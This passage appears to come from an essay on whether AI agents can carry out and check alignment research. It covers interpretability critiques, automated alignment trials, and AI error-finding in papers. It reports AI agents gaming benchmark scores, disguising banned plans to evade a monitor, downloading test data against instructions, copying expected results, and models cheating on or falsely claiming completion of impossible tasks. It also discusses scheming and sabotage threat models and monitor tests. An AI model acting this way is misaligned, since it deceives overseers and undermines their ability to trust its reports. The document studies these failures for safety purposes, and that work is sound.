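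Developers can improve a model's output with best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highest. An OpenAI paper stated that this shifts the model's output by exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, in a standard measure called KL divergence. Ahmad Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true shift is 0, but the formula gives 0.64. The formula is close to correct for long answers that rarely repeat, so the error may have done little harm. But later studies of models optimised too heavily for a reward model had used the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had redone their calculations.

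**Locating and editing facts.** Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's processing of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored one layer at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The results pointed to certain middle layers, and by changing one of these they could make the model place the tower in Rome. Peter Hase and colleagues then found almost no relationship, across individual facts, between how strongly this tracing pointed to a layer and how well editing that layer worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where the fact did not seem to be, so the tracing results did not explain why the editing method worked.

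**Contrast-consistent search.** *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced a way to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

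(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

which makes the probabilities add up to one and pushes them towards 0 and 1.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this condition. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe can favour "Yes" with complete confidence when the word is present and "No" when it isn't. Both terms are then zero, although the probe has detected only the word. In experiments, the method picked up irrelevant words and the opinions of a character in the prompt. Fabien Roger had posted related doubts on an online forum within about three months of the original paper. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the objection that the most prominent feature need not be knowledge, and tries to remove some of the distracting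 features.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would match a concept people could recognise and monitor. In early 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage over simpler probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large public collection of these autoencoders the year before, reported that a simple probe was better at detecting harmful requests and said the team would give autoencoders lower priority. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied Adebayo's idea to autoencoders and found that those built for models with random weights could get interpretability scores similar to those built for trained models. These results weaken the case for using autoencoders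 as detectors, but the tool may still help researchers discover concepts they did not know to look for.

The three most recent claims in the table stood for 11 to 18 months before someone challenged them, which is quick by the standards of psychology. The critics could use models that anyone can download, and each could make a simple comparison with a random network, an irrelevant word or a plainer probe. A claim that a model has no hidden aims cannot be checked this way, because nobody has a comparison model whose aims they know for certain in every situation. The checking also depended on a small group of people. Been Kim co-wrote both the saliency checks and the study of fact editing, and Rohin Shah co-wrote both the critique of contrast-consistent search and DeepMind's report on autoencoders.

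### Why frontier results are harder to check

Outsiders could not have done most of this checking on the strongest commercial models, because the developers sell access to the answers but keep the weights private. Without the weights, they cannot train a probe on a model's internal activity or replace the weights with random ones. Even tests of the answers are uncertain, because a company can change the model behind a product name. Singh and colleagues noted that a model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the one customers could use.

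Claims about training are even harder to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Comparing two training methods at that scale with five random seeds each, as in Henderson's experiment, would cost over a billion dollars. Researchers use smaller models instead, but a developer can reply that the result does not apply to its larger ones. Outside evaluators who get access may not be able to publish what they find, as with Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment.

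Models also disappear. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI restored their access. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had dropped out of Chatbot Arena's comparisons without notice, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, which keeps later retests possible but does not let outsiders run them.

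A developer's own AI researchers could avoid most of these obstacles, since the developer can give them the weights, the training logs and the retired models. They might check claims about frontier models faster than any outside group. But their findings would be as hard for outsiders to verify as the original claims.

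## Trials of AI systems as researchers and as checkers

AI agents have outperformed experienced people on some alignment research problems where a program can score every attempt. They can also rerun published analyses and search for errors much more cheaply than people can. But the empirical papers they write on their own often contain serious errors, and there is much less evidence that they can judge whether a question or a measure is the right one.

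### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by letting a weak model label the examples from which a stronger model learns. The strong model may simply copy its teacher's mistakes, so the aim is a training method that makes it better than its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this. They scored each method by how much of the gap in accuracy it closed:

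(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that is right 81% of the time scores 0.7.

Each agent had an isolated workspace and a different starting direction, and all nine shared findings and code through a forum. The models they trained had to pick the better of two chat replies. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method scored 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored at most 0.23. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because they could invent new methods while the humans tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test.

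Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both. The other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production Claude model, it gained only half a point, which could be due to chance, though they suspect they had not adapted the method well.

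The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. They kept the luckiest of many runs, exploited accidental patterns in the data and worked out some hidden answers from changes in the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test such methods on entirely new data.

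Agents that chose their own starting points crowded into a few approaches and made slower progress. Competition for credit helps spread human scientists across different approaches, but here the experimenters had to spread the agents out by assigning them directions.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied the same approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the earlier results, described a new training method in a short paper and used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result, much as in preregistration. An AI monitor read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used test data or copied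 the behaviour of a stronger model.

For each failure, the researchers used three to five benchmarks and measured how far a method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
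|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
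| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For the human baseline, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the result for deception at 85% for the agents and 20% for people. However, the 85% is an average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed about 68% of the gap.

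The people also had a single attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement error too high by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The gains carried over better than in April. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model on all ten failures, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Trained models also behaved better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios. The methods therefore seem to have changed the models' behaviour and not only their scores, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. When agents worked against only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over.

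There is weaker evidence that they did so without harming the models' other abilities. On a test of following instructions, the check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if the training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The methods probably did some harm that the check was too imprecise to detect.

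The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 search the agents' records for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to evade the monitor. None of these became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, because the same model did the research and looked for cheating, and it may not recognise everything a person would call cheating.

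In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% score came from the Petri audit that the agent had been optimising for, so no hidden test checked whether the gain was real.

### More open-ended research

Agents that write a whole paper have more to get right than agents that tune a method against a benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes an economics project that generated 1,000 such papers on the effects of government policies between January and April 2026. An AI verifier found errors in every paper and severe ones in 842, according to *The Economist*, as quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). *The Economist* also had a verification firm examine 100 papers from the five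 top economics journals, and one in ten had a grave error. The two checks are not directly comparable, and the journal papers had already passed a highly selective process, so the gap between AI and an ordinary economist's first draft is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None of the papers met all the criteria that scientists had set.

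Theoretical work has gone better. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of agents to make progress in optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any ideas. They found no major scientific error in the part of the output they checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs step by step. But they estimate that fully reviewing the work would take them months, while the agents produced it in weeks.

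### Rerunning published analyses

Leading economics journals have long required authors to deposit a package of their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 of these packages from five journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

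The 78% counts articles with at least one mismatch, which does not necessarily make an article's conclusion wrong. An article can contain hundreds of numbers. If it has 300, and each has a 0.5% chance of not matching the rerun, there is a 78% chance of at least one mismatch. The count also combines trivial discrepancies with serious ones, and the authors' mistakes with the workflow's. Other checks suggest that most flags of this kind are minor. The firm that examined 100 journal papers for *The Economist* raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but found grave errors in only one paper in ten. Most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found in machine learning papers were also minor.

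Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. But an estimate close to zero can double without changing the conclusion, and an article with many estimates was counted even if only one of them changed this much.

Reruns match the original results more often when the target is narrower. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that tried to reproduce up to three estimates from each of 92 studies. It succeeded for 87%, and the failures came from incomplete data or code.

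Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers where people already knew the right result. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Codex often gave up when a package needed missing software or pointed to files on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time.

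Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the available data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. The researchers then asked the agents to look for defensible analyses that agreed with the paper. Codex's accuracy fell further, to 60%, while Claude Code's rose to 70%, so most of Claude Code's drop seems to have come from seeing the paper. Ten tasks are too few to give exact rates. A developer could avoid the problem by hiding the published result until the agent has reported its own.

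Older results are much worse and are weak evidence about current systems. Alizadeh and colleagues cite PaperBench, on which agents try to replicate machine learning papers from a 2024 conference; the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. On CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning authors' code, the best agent completed 19% of the hardest tasks in 2024. On CORE-Bench's social science papers, with titles and authors removed, Claude Code now gets 88.9% of tasks right and Codex 76.5%.

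Working with AI has not always helped people either. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 people to 103 teams, which reproduced social science results and looked for coding errors. Teams using ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that left most of the work to it, but no better than teams without AI. The experiment used chatbots that predate today's coding agents, so the result may no longer hold.

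### Searching for errors in papers and records

AI has improved fastest at finding known kinds of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott catalogued errors that can occur in policy research and measured how many different models detect. In early 2025 the best models found about 30%, a rate similar to that of the human reviewers in the medical journal trials. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July one model found 99%.

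The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. Models miss more when a paper has several, as most of the AI-generated economics papers probably do. The models' stated confidence is also a poor guide to which papers still need a human reader. The benchmark only measures detection of the kinds of error in its catalogue.

Auditors do much better when they can read a full record of the research. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI research system that saves every step of its work. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying stars, altered 25 to make them false, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that were actually false. A perfect auditor would score 1, and one that flagged every claim would score 0.67. The auditor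 scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report.

An auditor this good would still raise many false alarms in ordinary research, where far fewer than half of the claims are false. Suppose it flags 96.5% of false claims and 3.5% of true ones, which would fit its score. If only 2% of claims are false, about 36% of the claims it flags will be false. That may be acceptable if someone can check each flagged claim quickly.

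Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into an AI-written paper. The four who had an audit agent as well as the paper and code found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups were tiny, but the difference was large.

An audit agent also traced a real problem in this project. The research system had downloaded test data against its instructions. The researchers identified the round in which this happened, restored the last clean version and resumed the work with stricter controls. They completed all four steps of correction, from detecting the error to replacing the result. Human scientists can rarely do this so neatly, because few could return a project to its state before the mistake.

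### How a biased literature misleads an AI researcher

Agents that search for errors in a single project can still take false claims from the published literature. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs out with use. An AI system asked for ways to improve self-control might find the original experiment, many follow-up studies and reviews that treat the effect as real, then write a coherent proposal for exercises or schedules that conserve willpower. If it had also found the large 2016 replication, in which many laboratories saw little sign of the effect, it would have had reason to doubt the whole idea.

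The search could easily miss that replication. In Hardwicke and colleagues' sample, only about a fifth of the articles citing the original study also mentioned the replication. An agent that read five such articles at random would have about a one in three chance of finding no mention of it. An actual search for ways to save willpower favours articles that assume willpower can run out. A current model may well have learned about such a famous failure in training, so the greater danger is a little-known claim that failed to replicate without attracting attention.

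Chauhan measures the bias in a literature as the share of claims it presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, this is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. The 36% is the replication rate from the 2015 psychology project, which probably understates how many claims are true. Chauhan then supposes that an AI system favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it searches, 1.3 when it writes and 1.2 when it grades the result. Together these multiply the bias by 2.18. Chauhan based the factors on related studies and did not measure them in an AI researcher, so the total only illustrates how small biases can compound.

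Agents can follow the literature very closely. In the August trial, 98% of their methods on sycophancy used one published technique. This did little harm because the agents tested every method and could see whether it worked. An agent that only writes proposals or reviews can't catch its mistakes this way.

Chauhan recommends databases of null results and tests of whether AI systems notice retractions. An agent could also check FORRT's atlas of replications for every paper it relies on, which would take seconds. None of these measures would help with failures that nobody recorded.

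### Judging the question and the measure

AI has already greatly reduced the work of rerunning code, recomputing tables and searching long records for contradictions. There is much weaker evidence that AI can judge whether a question is worth asking or whether a benchmark measures the right thing. In the Anthropic trials, people had made those judgements before the agents started.

Human guidance seems to add little when research directions can be compared by a score. Chen and colleagues started 30 extra runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Queen and colleagues found a small benefit when a scientist steered their system's work on the effects of protein mutations. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects, compared with 0.53 when it worked alone. Neither comparison tested whether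 an agent could have chosen the measure on its own.

Studies in economics offer more direct evidence of a weakness. One, mentioned in the article that Cowen quotes, compared the AI-generated policy papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in their ideas, not in their execution. In another, Alexis Akira Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in a paper on economic theory but cannot yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. Toda's finding is compatible with detecting 99% of catalogued errors, because a model given a catalogue does not have to work out what to suspect.

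Developers could measure this ability more directly by planting invalid measures in studies as well as numerical errors. For example, they could give AI reviewers a study whose arithmetic is correct but whose "deception" benchmark actually tests memory, and count how many reviewers object to the benchmark.

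## Which conditions for correction carry over to populations of AI models

Two analyses draw different lessons for automated alignment research from the success of human science. One concludes that people could check much of this research about as well as they check biology or physics. The other concludes that science succeeded because scientists could make mistakes, discover them and try again, and that alignment researchers may not be able to do this. Both agree that some safety claims are easy to test and others are not, so they differ mainly on how much progress a developer can make by relying on the claims that are easy to test.

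### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can judge it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the other data and what else it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question in time, so people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it.

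Carlsmith attributes the good record of normal science to constant contact with experimental data and to formal methods such as mathematics. Fields with less of either, such as neuroscience with its limited access to living brains, progress more slowly. Much alignment research is in a strong position by this standard, because researchers can quickly query a model thousands of times, inspect its internals, and change parts of it to see what happens.

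Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental work first, then use it to help with conceptual work. For example, agents could run large numbers of experiments on methods of supervising AI to see which ones lead non-experts to the answers that experts already know. Carlsmith does not think experiments will be enough. Even a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

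In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter objected that normal science itself depends on conceptual thinking. Some sources say that brain cells reabsorb certain chemical signals in about 1 millisecond, and others say 10. The commenter believed that the shorter figure came from timing how long the chemical took to leave the gap between cells and wrongly assuming that it left by reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers, so resolving the disagreement requires someone to suspect that one experiment measures something other than reabsorption.

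Carlsmith replied that an experiment could test this suspicion once someone had it, so the example still counts as normal science. The commenter answered that people can check an AI reviewer's report that an idea is missing, but not its report that nothing is missing. This is a good objection, and it fits Toda's finding that AI is more useful for checking a suspected flaw than for suspecting one. Carlsmith's best reply is that companies that want AI to do biology or improve AI models will face the same problem and have commercial reasons to solve it.

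### The case that alignment lacks safe feedback

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a chain in which each generation of agents studies the safety of the next. They worry that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside scheming, in which agents covertly pursue aims of their own, and the case in which nobody finds a way to make the next model safe and everyone knows it.

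The argument starts from fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a model is safe. A developer cannot give a possibly dangerous model the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. People have often judged such questions badly. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned this idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists kept testing ideas and building on them. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

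Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors people notice but not the others, so the errors that remain are harder to see. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 70, and training removes 60 of those 70. Reviewers now find only 10 errors and may think the agent is seven times as reliable, but the 30 errors they cannot see remain, so the share of errors they catch has fallen from 70% to 25%.

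Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. They add that agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes, that reviewers will have far more work to review, and that some future arguments may be too complex for any person to follow.

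The assessment can fail at the final step, when the evidence is combined, even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If a developer treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely, but if the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together.

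Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If the shared theory is false, however, each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring either way. Reassuring papers then multiply the odds that the model is safe as follows:

| Reassuring papers | The theory is certainly true | The theory has a 10% chance of being false |
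|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 3 | × 2.5 |
| 3 | × 27 | × 7.5 |
| 10 | × 59,049 | × 10 |

A developer who initially thought scheming was 20% likely would put the risk at about 1 in 240,000 in the first case and 1 in 41 in the second. More papers of the same kind would hardly change the second figure. An experiment that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would raise the multiplier from 10 to about 100, so the developer should test the theory instead of funding an eleventh paper.

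Real shared assumptions are harder to find than this one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related, and that these dependencies can change when a new model gains an ability that earlier papers had ruled out.

Their argument is strongest for the final judgement about release. Developers can safely get feedback on many of the claims behind that judgement. For example, they can plant sabotage in a test environment and count how often a monitor catches it, and nobody is hurt if the monitor fails. It is harder to infer from planted sabotage by today's models whether the monitor would catch real sabotage by a stronger one. Carlsmith largely agrees about the stakes, noting that a company can retry a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

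People could also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. If they know it contains errors they cannot locate, each paper should change their minds less, and a thousand papers might persuade them no more than ten good ones. Their risk estimate could remain reasonable, but they would have learned little from a great deal of research. A developer in a hurry would also be tempted to take the papers at face value.

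### Human communities and AI populations compared

The models of learning over time suggested eight conditions that help a community settle on the truth. A population of AI researchers would have advantages and disadvantages on each:

| Condition | What helps an AI population | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued testing of rivals | A developer can assign agents to an unpopular answer | Agents left to themselves crowd into a few approaches |
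| Informative tests | Agents can repeat many experiments cheaply | Nobody can safely stage the most dangerous failures |
| Visible failures | Software can log every run | The developer decides what outsiders see |
| Independent checks | A developer can isolate agents and mix models | Agents share weights and training data |
| Fresh evidence | Agents can write new tests quickly | Models may recognise a test |
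| An outside standard | People can plant errors with known answers | No model's aims are known for certain |
| Rewards for being right | Agents have no careers to protect | Training rewards work that people approve of |
| Consequences for earlier claims | Software can trace every project that used a claim | Few outside users would notice a false safety claim |

Easy repetition and complete logs are the clearest advantages. Agents could rerun a doubtful experiment overnight with ten times the data, and readers could see from a full log how many failures had gone unpublished. Both advantages apply mainly to experiments on models that already exist.

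An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose when somebody refutes its paper, so it should admit mistakes more easily than a professor would. Training can weaken this advantage by having much the same effect as a career. If people reward confident, positive reports, the next version of the agent will write more of them, just as careless methods spread through Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories.

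The speed of AI models also creates more output to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. As the output outgrows what people can read, other agents will have to do more of the checking.

Human science also benefits from outsiders who rely on a result and so need to know whether it is true. BASF, for example, had to know whether Ostwald's process made ammonia. The main users of an internal safety result are the developer and its other agents, and the developer has a commercial reason to prefer favorable results. A rival company, an insurer or a government could provide some of the missing outside pressure to get results right, but only if it had enough access to repeat the tests.

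New people also bring change, as outsiders did when eminent life scientists died and left their subfields. In an AI population the newcomers are new models, and the current agents may write the newcomers' training data or grade their answers. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model generated sequences of numbers and a second model, trained only on those numbers, picked up a systematic tendency of the first. Nobody could have spotted the tendency by reading the numbers. A developer can reduce the risk of passing on such tendencies by training some models without help from the current agents and keeping older models as checkers, although all of them may have learned from much of the same internet text.

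### Errors of fact and flaws in aims

Scientists who disagree about a fact usually all want to know the truth. If a researcher thinks a benchmark measures honesty when it actually measures memory, they would normally want to know, so a colleague only has to produce the evidence. But a flaw in an agent's aims can weaken its motive to look for that flaw. Agents that slightly prefer reassuring results to accurate ones might correct one another's code well but seldom propose the experiment that would reveal this preference.

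Human scientists have bad motives too, including money and vanity. Science can often correct the resulting errors because rivals have different motives, and vanity gives scientists a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Copies of one AI model are poor substitutes for rivals because they may all have the same flaw.

A model can have flawed aims without having a secret plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on two models from earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. More knowledge would not necessarily have prevented either behavior. If a model is scheming, the comparison with human science becomes much weaker. Carlsmith notes that such a model could do good work in biology while sabotaging alignment research or withholding its best ideas.

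This matters for Christiano's claim that approximately corrigible agents would build better successors, because the claim assumes that the agents still want correction. A toy model shows how that wish interacts with the ability to find flaws. Let d be the size of the flaw in one generation's aims, from 0 (no flaw) to 1 (no wish for correction at all). The agents remove a share c(1 − d) of the flaw, where c is their skill at finding flaws, and training the next generation adds a new flaw e. The next generation's flaw is then

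d − c(1 − d)d + e.

If c is 0.5 and e is 0.08, removal and addition balance when d is 0.2 or 0.8. A population that starts below 0.8 moves towards 0.2. This resembles Christiano's broad basin of attraction, except that the flaw never disappears. A population that starts above 0.8 gets worse with every generation.

Now suppose that shared blind spots lower c to 0.3. Removal no longer keeps up with addition at any value of d, so the flaw grows from every starting point, even in agents that began with a strong wish for correction. But if people or unrelated models remove a further 20% of the flaw in each generation, whatever the agents want, the flaw settles at about 0.18 from any starting point.

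The numbers are invented, and real aims do not lie on a single scale. But the model suggests a qualified version of the claim, that approximately corrigible researchers can improve one another if they find flaws faster than training adds them. Good motives alone do not guarantee that, and checks that do not depend on the agents' motives are especially valuable.

### Mixed model families

Using reviewers built on different companies' models probably adds independent checks, but fewer than the number of models suggests. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated how many independent agents a debating team is equivalent to as it grows. Depending on the test, this number approached a limit of between 1.2 and 1.7 for teams from one model family and between 1.8 and 2.9 for teams from three.

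*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as expected if the models failed independently. The gain depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear difference in shared errors between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, after allowing for ability. Developers should therefore measure shared errors directly, and again whenever a model changes, instead of inferring them from company names.

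Reviewers also need to form their views separately. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), Petter Törnberg, of the University of Amsterdam, recommends recording each reviewer's assessment before the reviewers see one another's. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested AI agents on planning a short route through 100 places. One method, in which agents refine solutions together, produced routes 5% to 7% longer than the best of several separate attempts. However, route length is easy to measure, so picking the best attempt took no judgement. Reviewers of a claim that is harder to check would still have to decide which assessment to believe.

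### Rewards for refutation

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a working system of about 10,000 agents that compete for computing time. A person sets the budgets and broad topics but assigns no tasks. Some agents act as sceptics and can win funding to repeat or refute earlier work. The system records their negative results as contributions, and they never exchange messages with the agents they check.

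One early project reported that language models train more efficiently if they grow from a smaller trained model. A group with no stake in the claim rebuilt the experiment and included the computing used to train the smaller model, which might have wiped out the gain. The group found an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to saving about 30% of the computing. Other groups that tested the claim did not all agree, so the person in charge opened a new round of funding to settle it.

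The system has therefore produced real tests and kept a disagreement visible, but there is not yet evidence that it reaches the right answer. No outside reviewers had assessed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues had not compared the system with the same agents organised differently. Training efficiency is also much easier to measure than safety.

Telling an agent to be a sceptic may achieve little. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier work in which having one model fill three roles brought no improvement. In the same work, a team did better when a stronger model checked a weaker model's plan, and worse when the two models swapped roles. A developer that uses its best model for research cannot use the arrangement that helped, because it has no stronger model to do the checking.

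Enforced rules may work better than instructions. Asaria and colleagues cite a simulated market in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between AI agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. Törnberg warns that rewards can also go wrong, because agents rewarded for reviews may write superficial ones or make deals with one another. Törnberg also warns that agents may challenge sound work for strategic reasons, so refutations need to be checked too.

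### Revisable records

Törnberg proposes that journals for AI research treat publication as provisional. The record would still show that a paper appeared, but it would show separately whether the paper's claim still stands, and it would link each correction to later work that relied on the claim. This addresses a weakness of human science, where authors keep citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction.

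Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that allows correction after publication and keeps a public log of decisions. He has not yet reported results on how well it corrects errors. A good record can spread corrections, but agents still have to find the errors.

### Questions with known answers

Developers can test both agents and methods of supervision on questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that only experts can judge, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Carlsmith would use similar tests to choose between methods of supervision.

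These tests are probably the best available way to measure how well a population corrects itself. But Bowkis and colleagues caution that agents that do well on such questions may do worse on the ones that matter, and nobody can measure the difference directly when the answers are unknown. A developer could check whether success on easier questions predicts success on harder ones with known answers, but applying that result to questions nobody can yet answer would still be an extrapolation.

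### Human checks at chosen points

Carlsmith suggests that people could review automated research as it proceeds and step in only when they see a problem. This keeps the research fast, but it works only if they notice the problems. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it in front of them. Bowkis and colleagues think that better training for reviewers, clearer displays and structured discussion would help but probably wouldn't be enough.

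Random checks are good for estimating how common errors are, but not for removing them. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers a month and people closely examine 50 chosen at random. If they find no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, or 58 papers. If they notice only half of the serious errors in the papers they examine, the rate could be as high as 11.6%, or 116 papers.

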